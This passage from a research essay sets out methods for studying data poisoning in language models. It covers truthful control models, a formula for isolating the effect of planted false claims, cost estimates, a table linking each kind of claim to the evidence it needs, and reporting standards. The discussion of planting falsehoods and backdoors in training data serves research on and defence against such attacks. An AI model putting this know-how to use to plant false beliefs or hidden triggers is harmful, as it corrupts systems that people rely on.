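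Tian and Rizoiu's truthful control models are a good example to follow. After training on false capitals, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU than before, but only 0.3 points lower than the model trained on true capitals, so most of the loss came from the extra training rather than the false content. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that models trained on false statements kept asserting them while their writing became repetitive, and the same control would help to explain that result.

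Tian and Rizoiu also trained a second truthful model with a different random seed (B), because even two clean models disagree on some questions. Call the model trained on false statements P and its first truthful control A. If T(X, Y) is the share of cases in which model X chooses correctly and model Y chooses the planted falsehood, the effect beyond ordinary disagreement is

T(A, P) − ½ · [T(A, B) + T(B, A)]

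Based on Bordt and Pawelczyk's training time, three full-length pretraining runs with false documents and two with true ones would cost about $29,000. Five quarter-length runs would add about $7,000. Fine-tuning, post-training and testing would cost extra, but the total would still be far less than for one 32-billion-parameter Olmo run.

### Which agreement supports which claim

A proxy can be good enough for some kinds of claims but not others, so a single verdict on whether it "works" would not be very useful.

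| What a study claims | What a proxy and pretraining from scratch would have to share |
|---|---|
| An effect can occur | The effect appears in both after post-training |
| One condition strengthens an effect | The difference has the same sign in both |
| Some claims are easier to plant than others | The claims fall in much the same order |
| An effect has a certain size | The sizes match, or one formula converts them |
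| A particular mechanism causes an effect | The same intervention inside the network changes the behaviour in both |

For size, researchers could fit a line across the planted claims:

effect in pretraining = a + b · effect in proxy

Perfect agreement would mean a = 0 and b = 1. A proxy with b = 0.3 would still be useful if the line correctly predicted the effects of claims left out of the fit. If b differed between backdoors and false claims, or between small and large models, each group would need its own correction. Even if no single line fitted, the claims could still rank in the same order in the simulation as in real pretraining.

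Any agreement would apply only to the kinds of material and model sizes tested. A proxy that correctly ranks false claims might still get the direction of the effect wrong for documents about badly behaved AIs, as late training did in Tice and colleagues' experiment. To support a claim about model size, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with at least one other size, and the smaller model must be able to learn the behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk's 179-million-parameter model did badly on even the simplest mathematics problems after the same practice that helped their larger models.

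### What a contamination study should report

Most researchers will still be able to run only a proxy, but they can report it in enough detail for later comparison. They should give the number of planted documents, the tokens in them, the number of exposures to each document and the contamination rate. They should also estimate how much genuine text on the subject the model was trained on. The report should include the starting checkpoint, how the weights were updated, and the learning rate compared with the original run's rate at that point. Few papers report how many tokens of other text came between the last exposure and the test, although forgetting makes this one of the most important figures.

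Researchers should report results before and after post-training, using more than one kind of test, because direct questions alone can mislead. The format of a test matters too. Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in one format and asked them in another. Their models did worse on those questions than on unseen ones, so testing only in the second format would have missed the memorisation.

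The paper should then state whether its claim concerns the existence, direction, ranking, size or mechanism of an effect, and cite any evidence that the proxy is reliable for that kind of claim. Publishing the planted documents and the unused control documents would let a developer include the same material in a much larger pretraining run.
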